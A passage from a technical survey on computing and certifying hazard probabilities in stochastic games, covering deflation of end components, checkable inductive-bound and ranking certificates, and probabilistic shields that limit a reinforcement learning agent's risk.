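This also accounts for an adversary that stays inside for a long time and chooses when to leave. Staying inside does not by itself help the adversary, since T contains no hazard states. Whenever it leaves, it must use one of the exits, and none of them has a value higher than the best exit value.

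To prove this, let b be the best exit value, and suppose the upper bounds u are correct, so u ≥ h everywhere. Define w as the smaller of h and b inside T, and as h everywhere else. The aim is to show that the controller can play so that the expected value of w never rises.

- In a state with w = h, the controller plays a strategy that is optimal for the true values. The expected value of h then doesn't rise, and w is nowhere larger than h.
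- In a state of T with h > b, the controller plays the strategy that attains the exit value. If the adversary's action can lead out of T, the expected value of u in the next state is at most b, and w is nowhere larger than u. If the action can't lead out, the next state lies in T, where w is at most b by definition.

Since w equals 1 on the hazard, the probability of ever reaching the hazard from s is at most w(s), by the argument from the first section. When s is in T, this is at most b.

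The proof holds for any set T without hazard states and any choice of controller strategies, provided that the calculation counts every action that can lead out of T. T need not be bloated, and the strategies need not look optimal under the current estimates. A program that mistakes an ordinary end component for a BEC, or picks a poor reply for the controller, may therefore waste time or obtain a weak cap, but it won't certify a dangerous state as safe. The 2009 stopping rule didn't guarantee this, because its bound could fall below the true value.

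The lemma works in one direction only. A best exit value above λ doesn't make every state in T unsafe, because T may contain states from which the adversary can't reach the best exit.

### Deflating the guard game

Deflation lowers every upper bound in T that exceeds the best exit value to that value. In the guard game, each round changes the upper bound from u to u/3 + 1/3. The lower bound follows the ordinary updates from the third section.

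| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 14/27 ≈ 0.519 |
| 4 | 0.445 | 41/81 ≈ 0.506 |
| 5 | 0.465 | 122/243 ≈ 0.502 |

After k rounds of deflation, the upper bound exceeds the true value by 1/(2 · 3^k). Four rounds therefore certify the start state at λ = 0.51. The start state also belongs to the safe region at λ = 0.5, but no finite number of rounds certifies it there because the bound always stays above 1/2.

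The upper bound, which plain updates never moved, now converges faster than the lower bound. After k rounds the lower bound is still 1/(4 · 1.5^k − 2) below 1/2, so it determines when the run stops. With ε = 0.01, the run stops after nine rounds. An engineer who only wants to know whether the site is safe at λ = 0.51 can stop after four.

The bound approaches 1/2 gradually because a strike against a holding guard has a one-in-three chance of leaving play at the start state, so the exit value includes the old, inflated estimate for that state. Solving x = (1 + x)/3 would give 1/2 in one step. This works here because striking and holding remain the right choices throughout, but in larger games the right choices can change as the bounds fall.

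The older snowball game, where a strike against a holding guard always succeeds, is a useful check on the method because its start state is a BEC even though the bound of 1 is correct. The guard's trapping strategy is to hold, and a strike against a holding guard is worth 1, so deflation leaves the bound at 1.

### Three rooms and three passes

A single cap is often too coarse for a whole BEC, so after deflating T, the algorithm removes the states with the best exit value, finds the end components among the remaining states, and deflates those in turn. It repeats this until no end component is left.

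Grobelna and colleagues demonstrate the recursion on a three-state game with exit values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, for which it gives hazard values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.45. The museum example below has the same exit and hazard values but different rules.

A thief is in one of three rooms: a cloakroom, a vault or a gallery. In each round the thief either waits or attempts a theft, which ends in success or capture. If the thief waits, the guard chooses the thief's next room by opening and locking doors. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 in the cloakroom and 0.7 in the vault. The gallery has two display cases, and the guard can watch only one of them in each round. An attempt on the watched case always fails, and an attempt on the other succeeds with probability 0.9.

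The hazard values are easy to find directly. A guard who always sends a waiting thief to the cloakroom makes waiting worth at most 0.2. In the gallery, the best strategy for both players is to toss a coin to choose a case, so an attempt there succeeds with probability 0.45.

All three upper bounds start at 1, and plain updates never lower them, because waiting always seems to be worth 1. The three rooms form a BEC because waiting is the only hazardous strategy in each, and play stays in the three rooms whatever the guard does against it. The guard may therefore watch either case in the exiting sub-game, and the exit value of the gallery is 0.45. The thief gets 0.9 only by guessing correctly, so 0.9 would be the wrong exit value.

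| Pass | Set deflated | Best exit | Cloakroom | Gallery | Vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | All three rooms | 0.7, in the vault | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Cloakroom and gallery | 0.45, in the gallery | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Cloakroom | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 |

At λ = 0.5, the first pass certifies nothing, and the second certifies the cloakroom and the gallery together. The third improves the bound for the cloakroom without changing the safe region. In the same round, one update of the lower bound gives the exact values 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7, which rules out the vault.

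In this museum, the recursion only saves time, because the next round would search for BECs again anyway. With all bounds at 0.7, an attempt in the vault is as good as waiting, so that search would drop the vault and find the other two rooms without the recursion.

The recursion becomes necessary if we change the example slightly. Suppose an attempt in the vault succeeds with probability 0.35, ends in capture with probability 0.15, and otherwise changes nothing. The hazard value of the vault is still 0.7, but its exit value is now 0.35 + u/2. Without the recursion, the common bound for all three rooms would fall to 0.85, 0.775, 0.7375 and so on, but never reach 0.7. Waiting in the vault would therefore always look better than an attempt, and the three rooms would form one BEC forever. The bound for the cloakroom would tend to 0.7, more than three times its true risk. With the recursion, the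 cloakroom and the gallery get their correct bounds in the first round.

Grobelna and colleagues' printed run of their three-state game contains errors. Their matrices for the third state disagree with each other. For one state taken alone, they give an exit value of 0.2, but under their definition only one of the controller's actions is trapping there, and the exit value is 0.45, which also changes the later passes. They end the run after two rounds with a tolerance of 0.001, but the gap between the bounds after k rounds is 0.2 · 2^(−k), which is 0.05 after two rounds and falls below 0.001 only after eight. The hazard values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.45 are still correct. The same game is also a counterexample to the 2019 algorithm of Eisentraut and colleagues.

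### Are the bounds always correct?

A correct algorithm must keep the lower bound at or below h and the upper bound at or above it in every round. The lemma about best exits shows that deflation keeps this condition true. For the Bellman updates, the May 2025 preprint by Grobelna and colleagues relies on Lemma 34(i), which is false as printed. It states that a Bellman update never raises any valuation above the true value.

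A chain with two undecided states is a counterexample to this. Play always moves from the first state to the second, and from there reaches the hazard or permanent safety with probability 1/2 each, so both states have hazard value 1/2. If the current estimates are 0.5 for the first state and 1 for the second, the update copies the second state's old estimate to the first, raising the first state's correct estimate of 0.5 to 1.

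The soundness proof doesn't need such a strong statement. It needs two weaker ones:

- If all estimates are at most h, they are still at most h after an update.
- If all estimates are at least h, they are still at least h after an update.

The third section's argument for estimates above h also works for estimates below h. The first statement doesn't apply to the estimates in the two-state chain, because some of them are above h.

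After a program lowers some upper bounds by means other than Bellman updates, the next Bellman update might raise one of them again. The program can prevent this by always keeping the smaller of the old and new bounds, which is correct because both bounds are.

### Do the bounds always meet?

The lower bound converges to h by itself. The upper bound never rises and never falls below h, so it has a limit U*. The proof that U* equals h is by contradiction.

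Suppose U* is larger than h somewhere. By the theorem in the previous section, there is then a BEC T under U* made up of states where the gap U* − h is largest. For each state s in T, let κ be a local controller strategy that is optimal for the true values. Against κ, no adversary action can raise the expected value of h above h(s) or lead to a larger gap, so none can raise the expected value of U* above U*(s).

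Some actions are worth exactly U*(s), and these can only lead to states with the same largest gap. If we draw the arrows from the previous section's proof for all such actions, we can choose T so that no arrow leaves it. Every action that can leave T against κ is then worth strictly less than U*(s). The strategy κ is also trapping, because it is optimal under U* and keeps play in T. So the best exit value of T is below M, the largest value of U* in T. Deflation would lower the bound wherever it equals M, so U* can't be the limit.

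The last step contains a difficulty. The algorithm works with the bounds of the current round and never with their limit, and a strategy that is trapping in the limit may not be trapping in any round before it. Another variant of the guard game shows what can go wrong:

- If the attacker strikes while the guard searches, the guard catches the attacker.
- If the attacker strikes while the guard holds, a fight begins, and each side wins it with probability 1/2 in the next round.
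- If the attacker lurks while the guard searches, the post is left open. In each later round, the hazard occurs with probability 0.4, the site becomes safe forever with probability 0.1, and otherwise the post stays open.
- If the attacker lurks while the guard holds, nothing changes.

The open post has hazard value 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the start state has hazard value 1/2. A guard who always holds risks at most one fight. An attacker who strikes with probability 1/4 in every round gets 1/2 against a hold and at least 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.6 against a search.

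The upper bound for the open post reaches 0.8 only in the limit, and the bound for the start state follows one round behind.

| Updates | Fight | Open post | Start state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.825 |

Before the first update, holding is a trapping strategy, but the bound for the fight is still 1, so the exit value is 1 and deflation changes nothing. After that update, the open post always has a slightly lower bound than the start state. Searching is then the guard's only optimal reply under these bounds, and if the attacker lurks, searching moves play out of the start state. So there is no trapping strategy in any later round.

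Ordinary updates solved the problem in the building with the police option when a trapping strategy was missing, but they don't solve it here. If the algorithm leaves such states to the ordinary updates, the bound for the start state tends to 0.8. At λ = 0.6, the site would then remain undecided forever, although its true risk is 0.5. The bound would still be correct, so nobody would certify a dangerous state as safe, but the stopping rule would fail on this game.

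The lemma about best exits holds for any reply by the controller, so the algorithm can avoid this problem by letting the guard hold even when searching looks better under the current bounds. A strike is then the only exit. It is worth 1/2 after the first update, so the bound drops immediately to its true value.

This idea gives a variant that converges in every game. In each state, it takes the lowest exit value that any of the controller's local strategies, trapping or not, can achieve. It applies the recursive deflation to every maximal end component, bloated or not, that lies outside the hazard and the core.

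To see why this works, suppose again that the limit U* is too high, and take T, κ and M as before. In late rounds, the bounds are so close to U* that every action leading out of T against κ is worth less than M by some fixed margin. The recursion starts with an end component that contains T. As long as it removes only states outside T, T stays whole inside one of the smaller components. It eventually reaches a component whose best exit belongs to a state in T. Any action that leaves this component also leaves T, so the best exit value is below M by the margin, and deflation lowers every bound in T below M. This is a contradiction, because one state in T has M as its limit, and a bound that never rises can't be below its limit.

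The variant has a simpler proof but requires more computation. Which actions count as exits depends on which actions the controller uses with positive probability, so the algorithm may have to try every non-empty subset of the controller's actions in a state. Three actions give seven subsets, and twenty give more than a million. Where trapping strategies exist, they narrow the choice of subsets, and by searching for BECs the algorithm avoids deflating components that ordinary updates already handle.

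### Better estimates can give a worse bound

The same game shows that deflation is not monotone. Suppose the current upper bounds are 1 for the start state, 1 for the open post and 0.5 for the fight. Holding is then a trapping strategy, the exit value is 0.5, and deflation lowers the bound for the start state to 0.5. Tightening the bound for the open post to 0.9 makes searching the guard's only optimal reply. No trapping strategy remains, and the best available bound for the start state is 0.9.

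A Bellman update never does this, because lowering the estimates it starts from never raises its result. The standard theorems about convergence from above rely on this property, so they don't cover a procedure that includes deflation. The convergence proof therefore has to follow the actual sequence of bounds to its limit.

When deflation is based on trapping strategies, a run that starts with better upper bounds, perhaps from an earlier analysis of part of the system, can temporarily have looser bounds than a fresh run. Engineers may notice this too, since they would expect the better start to give tighter bounds in every round. Keeping the smaller of the old and new bounds ensures that the bounds never rise above their starting values, but they can still be looser than the fresh run's.

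### Costs and limits

Each round solves several small linear programs per state: one for each of the two Bellman updates, up to two for every test for a hazardous strategy, and at least one for every exit value. The search may repeat its tests each time a component loses states, and the recursion may go as many levels deep as there are states in the component. A component of a thousand states could therefore need a thousand passes in a single round, although states drop out one at a time only in unusual games.

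These steps are unnecessary if the game has no end components outside the hazard and the core. One decomposition at the start is enough to check this.

The number of rounds is the more serious limit. Deflation does not improve the lower bound, so the number of rounds can still be doubly exponential, as in the Purgatory games.

With exact fractions, the number of digits can grow from round to round, as in the guard game, where the first lower bounds are 1/4, 5/14 and 19/46. Ordinary computer arithmetic avoids this growth by rounding, but the test for hazardous strategies depends on exact ties, which rounding can break. If the upper bound in the guard game has reached 0.5001 and the program treats strategies within 0.001 of the best as optimal, it counts the coin toss as optimal, classifies the start state as no longer bloated, and stops deflating. The error is harmless here because the bound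 is already within 0.0001 of the true value.

Errors in the values themselves are more dangerous, because they could push an upper bound below h. A program can guard against this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down, if it also controls the errors of its linear programming solver. The lemma about best exits requires only that the current upper bounds are at least h, so it still applies after rounding.

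Grobelna and colleagues presented the method at the logic conference LICS in 2025. They left the implementation to future work, and no public implementation seems to have appeared by December 2026. So there are no running times for concurrent games like those in the third section for the turn-based algorithms. It isn't known how often BECs occur in realistic models, how many rounds deflation typically takes, or whether the search takes longer than the updates.

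## Certificates that can be checked independently

An engineer who receives an upper bound on the risk normally has to trust the program that computed it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of error that can make the program's result wrong: programming mistakes, unsound algorithms or shortcuts, rounding, and faults in external libraries. The 2009 stopping rule for concurrent games is an example of the second kind, because its bound could fall below the true risk.

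A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with its result, which lets a much simpler program confirm the result and so reduces the need to trust the algorithm. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone who has them can check them by multiplying. An upper bound on the hazard value can serve as its own certificate, and a single Bellman update checks it.

### The test and its proof

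Suppose someone claims that the risk h(s) is at most u(s) in every state s, where u equals 1 on the hazard. Let B(u) be the result of applying one Bellman update to u. If B(u)(s) ≤ u(s) in every state, then u is an inductive bound, and every inductive bound is at least h.

For the proof, let L₀ be 1 on the hazard and 0 elsewhere, and let each Lₖ₊₁ be the update of Lₖ. Clearly L₀ ≤ u. Raising the estimates never lowers the result of an update, so if Lₖ ≤ u, then

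Lₖ₊₁ = B(Lₖ) ≤ B(u) ≤ u.

Every Lₖ is therefore at most u. Since the Lₖ converge to h, it follows that h ≤ u.

This is a special case of the Knaster-Tarski theorem. If an operation preserves the order between functions, its least fixed point is the lowest function that the operation does not raise. The hazard value h is the least fixed point of the Bellman update, a fact that *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) also uses. Therefore h is the smallest inductive bound.

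The checker solves one matrix game per state. It doesn't need the end components, and the check doesn't depend on how the solver found u. If the certificate also lists a local strategy for the controller in every state, the checker doesn't need to solve linear programs. It then computes the expected value of u for each adversary action and compares it with u(s).

A bound that is too low anywhere must fail the test, so the test would have exposed the 2009 error. But a bound can fail without being too low. The bounds of 0.5 and 1 for the two-state chain in the previous section are correct, but they fail because an update raises the first one. When a bound fails, the engineer has no proof and needs a different certificate.

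### The guard game again

The table shows the test for four proposed bounds on the risk in the start state of the guard game.

| Proposed bound | After one update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Passes, but is true of any game |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Proves a risk of at most 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Proves a risk of at most 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4375 | Fails |

Every number from 1/2 to 1 passes the check. These numbers are the fixed points that kept value iteration from coming down to the true value. They make it hard to compute a good bound, but they don't make the checker unsound, because each is a correct upper bound on the risk.

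The third row proves that the start state belongs to the safe region at λ = 0.5. Deflation alone never proves this in finitely many rounds, but a program that has reached 0.502 can guess 1/2 and run the test.

The hazard value in the two-gate game, 2 − √2, is irrational, but a slightly larger fraction can still serve as a certificate. An update lowers the estimate 0.586 to about 0.5858, so 0.586 passes the check. This settles the question at λ = 0.586, which the bounds 0.58 and 0.59 left undecided.

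The certificate also gives the controller a strategy, which is to play an optimal local strategy for the matrix game under u in every state. The risk from s is then at most u(s), by the argument in the first section. In the guard game, the only such strategy for a bound of 1/2 is to hold, but for a bound of 1 every guard strategy qualifies, including constant searching, which is certain to lose to an attacker who lurks.

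### Do deflated bounds pass?

If the program uses exact arithmetic, all the upper bounds from the previous section's algorithm are inductive. The initial bound is inductive because it is 0 on the sure-safe core, inside which the controller can keep the play, and 1 elsewhere. A Bellman update preserves this property because B(u) ≤ u implies B(B(u)) ≤ B(u).

Deflation preserves it too. Suppose u is inductive and the algorithm lowers it in an end component T to the best exit value b.

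- If deflation leaves a state's bound unchanged, the state still passes. It passed before, and lower estimates elsewhere cannot raise its update.
- If a state's bound drops to b, let the controller play the strategy that attains the exit value there. Adversary actions that can lead out of T are worth at most b, by the definition of the best exit. All other actions lead back into T, where every bound is now at most b. The update is therefore at most b as well.

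Where the controller has no trapping strategy, the exit value equals the value of the ordinary matrix game, so the controller can hold every action to at most b. The same argument applies to the variant that deflates all maximal end components outside the hazard and the core.

Lemma 34(i) of Grobelna and colleagues is therefore true for the bounds that their algorithm produces, although it is false for arbitrary upper bounds. An engineer should still run the test, because rounding or a programming mistake can break the property. So can mixing in bounds from another analysis, as the two-state chain shows.

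The variant converges in every game and uses only rational numbers if the game's probabilities are rational. So in such a game, whenever a state's hazard value is below λ, some inductive bound with rational values proves that the state is safe at level λ.

These fractions can need exponentially many digits if the bound is to be tight. This happens in the Purgatory Duel from the first section, where the controller needs doubly exponential patience to play even nearly optimally. If a tight inductive bound for the duel had only polynomially many digits, the linear programs for its matrix games would yield a nearly optimal strategy whose probabilities also had polynomially many digits, and those probabilities would not be small enough.

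The same difficulty delayed the search for short evidence. According to Asadi and Chatterjee, researchers claimed in 2004 that one could guess a nearly optimal strategy and check it in polynomial time, but the proof was wrong. A 2013 result shortened the adversary's strategies by writing their probabilities in floating-point form, but checking them required an oracle that solves NP problems. Asadi and Chatterjee's November 2026 proof removes the need for the oracle.

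### Why a claim for the adversary needs more

Checking that no Bellman update lowers x does not prove the opposite claim, that the adversary can force a risk of at least x(s). In the guard game, a claimed risk of 0.8 passes this check because an update leaves it unchanged, although the true risk is 0.5. An attacker who lurks forever keeps the estimate at 0.8 without reaching the hazard.

The mirrored test only proves that x is at most the greatest fixed point of the update. Phalakarn and Hasuo note that in turn-based games the best probability of staying safe is a greatest fixed point, so for safety the test does certify a lower bound. A guarantee of safety is therefore easier to certify than a guarantee of danger.

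To certify danger, one must also show that play makes progress towards the hazard. Chatterjee and colleagues do this with a ranking function r, which gives every state a whole number or infinity. Their conditions for MDPs carry over to games if the certificate includes a memoryless strategy for the adversary, since fixing that strategy leaves the controller with an MDP. The certificate is valid under the following conditions:

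1. In every state outside the hazard, the expected value of x after the round is at least x(s), whatever the controller does.
2. Hazard states have x = 1 and rank 0. From any other state with a finite rank, every controller action leaves a positive chance of moving to a state with a lower rank.
3. Every state with x(s) > 0 has a finite rank.

To see why this is enough, we stop play as soon as it reaches the hazard or a state with x = 0. Until then the rank is finite, and from a state of rank r, play has a positive chance of stopping within r rounds. The game has finitely many states, so these chances have a positive minimum, and play stops with probability 1. By the first condition, the expected value of x when play stops is at least x(s). Since x is 1 if play stopped at the hazard and 0 otherwise, play reaches the hazard with probability at least x(s).

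In the guard game, the attacker's fair coin and x = 1/2 form a valid certificate if the start state has rank 1 and capture has infinite rank. The expected value of x is 1/2 whether the guard searches or holds, and in both cases the hazard can occur in the next round. If the attacker only lurks, a guard who holds keeps play in the start state. A finite rank for that state would have to be lower than itself, so the rank must be infinite and the certificate fails.

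If only the adversary makes choices, the certificate does not have to list the adversary's strategy. The checker can compute ranks using only the actions that do not lower the expected value of x. In the building without a guard, a break-in succeeds with probability 0.4 from the cellar and 0.8 from the attic. If the claimed risk is 1 in both rooms, the only action the checker can use in each room is walking to the other. Each room's rank would have to exceed the other's, so both ranks are infinite and the checker rejects the claim. If the claimed risk is 0.8 in both rooms, the checker can also use breaking in from the attic. The attic then has rank 1 and the cellar rank 2, so the checker accepts the claim.

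### A verified checker for Markov decision processes

Chatterjee and colleagues developed these certificates into a working system for all finite MDPs. Certifying an upper bound requires only the numbers u, whichever player makes the choices, while certifying a lower bound requires both the numbers x and the ranks.

The system also covers the expected cost of reaching a target, where infinite values cause a similar problem. Suppose an attempt at a task costs 1 and succeeds with probability 1/2. The expected cost is 2, but infinity also satisfies the equation

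cost = 1 + 1/2 · cost.

A certificate of infinite cost must therefore also prove that the target may never be reached. It does so with a second kind of ranking function, which measures the distance to states from which the target cannot be reached.

The group used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to prove that a valid certificate implies the claimed bound. They then used it to generate an executable checker from the verified definitions. The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its result.

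An extended version of Storm, an established program for analysing probabilistic systems, produces the certificates. Its exact algorithm, policy iteration, needs little extra work to provide them, because the exact values pass the tests for both upper and lower bounds. The bounds from interval iteration, an approximate method, would also pass in exact arithmetic, but rounding often breaks the required inequalities.

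The group used two remedies for this. The first always rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down, which can slow convergence or prevent it. The second replaces the ordinary update by

new estimate = γ · old estimate + (1 − γ) · updated estimate

for some γ between 0 and 1. This slows convergence too, but makes the estimates eventually change in one direction at every step, which reduces the effect of rounding errors. Any bound that this mixed update does not raise also passes the ordinary test. Among the approximate methods, a combination of both remedies with γ = 0.05 worked best.

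Chatterjee and colleagues tested the system on a standard collection of models, plus others chosen for their non-trivial end components. Each run was limited to 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. Exact policy iteration or the best approximate method certified the results for 396 of 447 instances, and each method solved many instances that the other could not. The paper does not explain why the 366 standard and 71 additional instances it describes add up to 437 rather than 447.

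Producing a certificate usually multiplied the running time by at most 2 for policy iteration and by 1.5 to 4 for interval iteration. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually ran out of time. Running the verified checker as well roughly doubled the total time and caused some more timeouts. The checker took a few seconds for 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million, and much of that time was spent reading the input files.

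This overhead seems acceptable for a system whose failure would be expensive. During development, failed certificate checks also helped the group find mistakes in their own additions to Storm. The group left stochastic games to future work.

An earlier format, the Farkas certificate, comes from *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019). It is a solution to a system of linear inequalities and proves a single claim about an MDP, for example that the risk from the initial state is at most 0.01. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the original version applies only to MDPs without end components and has no verified checker. A later extension allows end components but must certify the MDP's decomposition into maximal end components. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau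 and colleagues, 2025) improves and implements that step. Its certificates can also cover several requirements at once, for example that a server answers every request with probability above 0.9 and fails with probability below 0.01.

Farkas certificates also identify a part of the system that is enough on its own to establish a lower bound. If the claim is that the risk is too high, an engineer can look for the fault in that part.

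### Certificates for games

*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) extends inductive bounds from MDPs to turn-based stochastic games and uses a certificate to describe a whole set of controller strategies. A strategy follows the certificate if its choices never raise the expected value of u. The risk from state s is then at most u(s), even if the strategy randomises and depends on the entire history.

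Their example is a robot on its way to a factory, which can take a safe path or a risky one where it gets stuck with probability 1/2. If the accepted risk is 0.25, a certificate can assign 0.25 to the robot's starting point, 0 to the factory and 1 to being stuck. A robot that takes the risky path with probability p follows the certificate if

p/2 ≤ 0.25,

so p can be anything up to 1/2. The tightest certificate assigns 0 to the starting point and allows only the safe path. An engineer who wants to leave the robot some freedom may therefore prefer a looser bound, and Baier and colleagues use a linear program to look for certificates that leave as much freedom as possible.

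The robot must also maintain the factory's machines again and again, which an inductive bound cannot guarantee. The full certificate therefore includes rules that forbid some actions, allow others only finitely often, and require certain actions to recur. These rules ensure that, with probability 1, the robot either does its job or leaves the safe region. Baier and colleagues have implemented the method as a proof of concept.

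*Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate that the adversary can force the hazard in games without chance but with infinitely many states. This ranking certificate assigns a real number to every state, and the initial state's number must be at least 0. In any state outside the hazard with a non-negative number, if it is the controller's turn, every move must lower the number by at least 1 without making it negative. If it is the adversary's turn, at least one move must do so. The number cannot keep falling by at least 1 without becoming negative, so an adversary who always chooses such a move reaches the hazard.

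The new method was tested on the Cinderella–Stepmother game, in which five buckets stand in a circle. In each round the stepmother distributes one litre of water among them, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. The stepmother wins if a bucket overflows, which she can force if the capacity is below 2 litres. Earlier automatic methods handled only particular capacities, up to 2 − 10⁻²⁰, whereas the new method handles 2 − ε for every positive ε at once.

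Real-valued ranks do not work for every infinite game. Suppose the controller first picks any number, however large, and the adversary then reduces it by 1 each round until it is negative, when the hazard occurs. The adversary always wins, but no initial rank is high enough for every number the controller might pick.

None of these systems covers concurrent games with chance. The upper-bound test at the start of this section applies to them, however. If the certificate lists the controller's local strategies, the checker needs only sums and comparisons, so extending a verified checker to these games should be much easier than verifying a solver that searches for bloated end components.

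### What a certificate leaves open

Even a perfect check proves a result only about the model given to the checker. In the system of Chatterjee and colleagues, that model is a list of states and transition probabilities. The program that produces this list from an engineer's description is not verified, so an error in that program could lead to a valid certificate for the wrong model.

The description of the game may also be wrong. Suppose that in the guard game, a strike against a holding guard actually leads to the hazard with probability 1/2 and to capture with probability 1/6, instead of 1/3 each. The true risk is then 3/4, although the certificate for 1/2 is still a correct proof about the game as described.

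If someone discovers the error, they can easily test the old certificate against the corrected model. A strike against a holding guard now has value 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, so the bound of 1/2 fails, while 3/4 passes. But testing a certificate against a model cannot show that the model's probabilities are wrong or that it omits a third option for the attacker.

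## Shields that keep a learning agent inside its allowed risk

A certificate comes with a controller strategy that meets the accepted risk level, but engineers usually want a controller that is also good at its task. A common way to get one is reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. However, the agent may have to try a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. Engineers can penalise accidents, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that penalties do not guarantee safety during or after training.

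A shield is a filter that lets the agent take only actions compatible with the safety requirement. Engineers compute it in advance from a model of the dangers. This model can leave out the rewards, so the agent can learn the task in any way the shield allows.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice. The learning algorithm must be able to work with such a list, and several common ones can. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one. It works with any learning algorithm, but the agent may credit a reward to the wrong action. For example, if a car's agent chooses to accelerate and the shield brakes instead, the agent may credit acceleration with the reward for braking. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried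 out.

The simplest shield protects the sure-safe core. In each core state, it allows exactly the controller actions that keep the game in the core whatever the adversary does. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, call such a shield maximally permissive, because it blocks only actions that would make safety impossible to guarantee.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this kind of shield on a simulated drone that delivers packages. Their model treats a second drone as an adversary trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided, even during training. It learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, though the unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield prevented collisions from the start.

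In the ship example, the same shield would keep the captain in the harbour for ever, because every voyage carries some risk. A more useful shield has to allow risky actions, so we have to decide how many.

### Limits on single actions

Early probabilistic shields evaluated each action separately. An action's risk was the probability of reaching the hazard if the agent took that action and then behaved as safely as possible.

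*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) compares this risk with the lowest risk available in the same state. Its shield multiplies the action's risk by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, and allows the action if the result is no higher than the lowest risk. A factor of 0.5 allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk. In the bay, where the strait has a risk of 0.3 and the reef 0.6, this shield would allow both routes. In the harbour, the lowest risk is 0, so any positive factor rules out sailing.

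Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, in which ghosts hunt the player through a maze. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations and modelled it as random, so the shield offers no guarantee if that behaviour changes. The shield also accounts for only the next ten steps. The table shows how many of its 300 training games the agent won.

| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield | Time to compute shield |
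|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps are too few to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still helped in the largest maze, where the average score rose from −129 to 340, because the player survived longer and collected more dots.

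Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) turned these ideas into a tool, *TEMPEST*, that computes shields for turn-based stochastic games as well as MDPs. Users can set an absolute threshold, for example that an action must leave a probability of at least 0.9 of avoiding a crash for the next 14 steps. They can also set a relative threshold, which compares actions by their probability of staying safe, whereas the shield of Jansen and colleagues compares them by risk. The difference is large when risks are small. Suppose the safest action has a risk of 1 per cent and the factor is 0.9. The shield of Jansen and colleagues then allows risks up to about 1.1 per cent, while *TEMPEST* requires a probability of staying safe of at least 0.9 × 0.99, which allows risks up to 10.9 per cent.

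### Small risks that add up

None of these thresholds limits the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues explain why with a chain of four decisions. At each one, the agent can choose harmless action A or action B, which leads to the hazard with probability 0.1. The accepted risk for the whole chain is also 0.1.

An agent that takes B once and then always A has a total risk of exactly 0.1, so a shield that judges single actions allows B at the first decision. If the agent survives, the same calculation applies at the second decision, and the shield allows B again. An agent that takes B all four times reaches the hazard with probability

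1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

more than three times the accepted risk, although the shield approved every step. The captain who kept sailing in an earlier section had the same problem.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the safety requirement with high probability. They considered a stricter rule based on the worst choices the agent could make later. In the chain, this rule blocks even A at the first decision, because three later uses of B would carry a risk of 27 per cent. The agent then has no allowed action, although always choosing A carries no risk.

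Another option is to record whether the agent has already used B. Könighofer and colleagues are sceptical, since such a shield restricts the agent because of a past risk even when nothing went wrong. They prefer to allow B each time. This is reasonable if the operator cares only about future risk. But an operator who has promised a risk of at most 10 per cent for the whole run also has to count past risks that turned out well.

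### A budget for the whole run

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this problem for MDPs by making the remaining risk part of the state. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the accepted risk. At every step, it chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and sets its budget for each possible next state.

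Let q be the current budget in state s, and let u be an inductive bound, such as a certificate from the previous section. The agent chooses a local strategy κ and a next budget q_t for every state t, subject to two conditions:

- No next budget is below the floor: q_t ≥ u(t) for every t.
- The expected next budget fits into the current one: Σ_b κ(b) Σ_t δ(s, b)(t) · q_t ≤ q.

Here b ranges over the agent's actions and δ(s, b)(t) is the probability of moving to t. The floor is 1 on the hazard, so the agent has to set aside one unit of budget for any outcome in which the hazard occurs.

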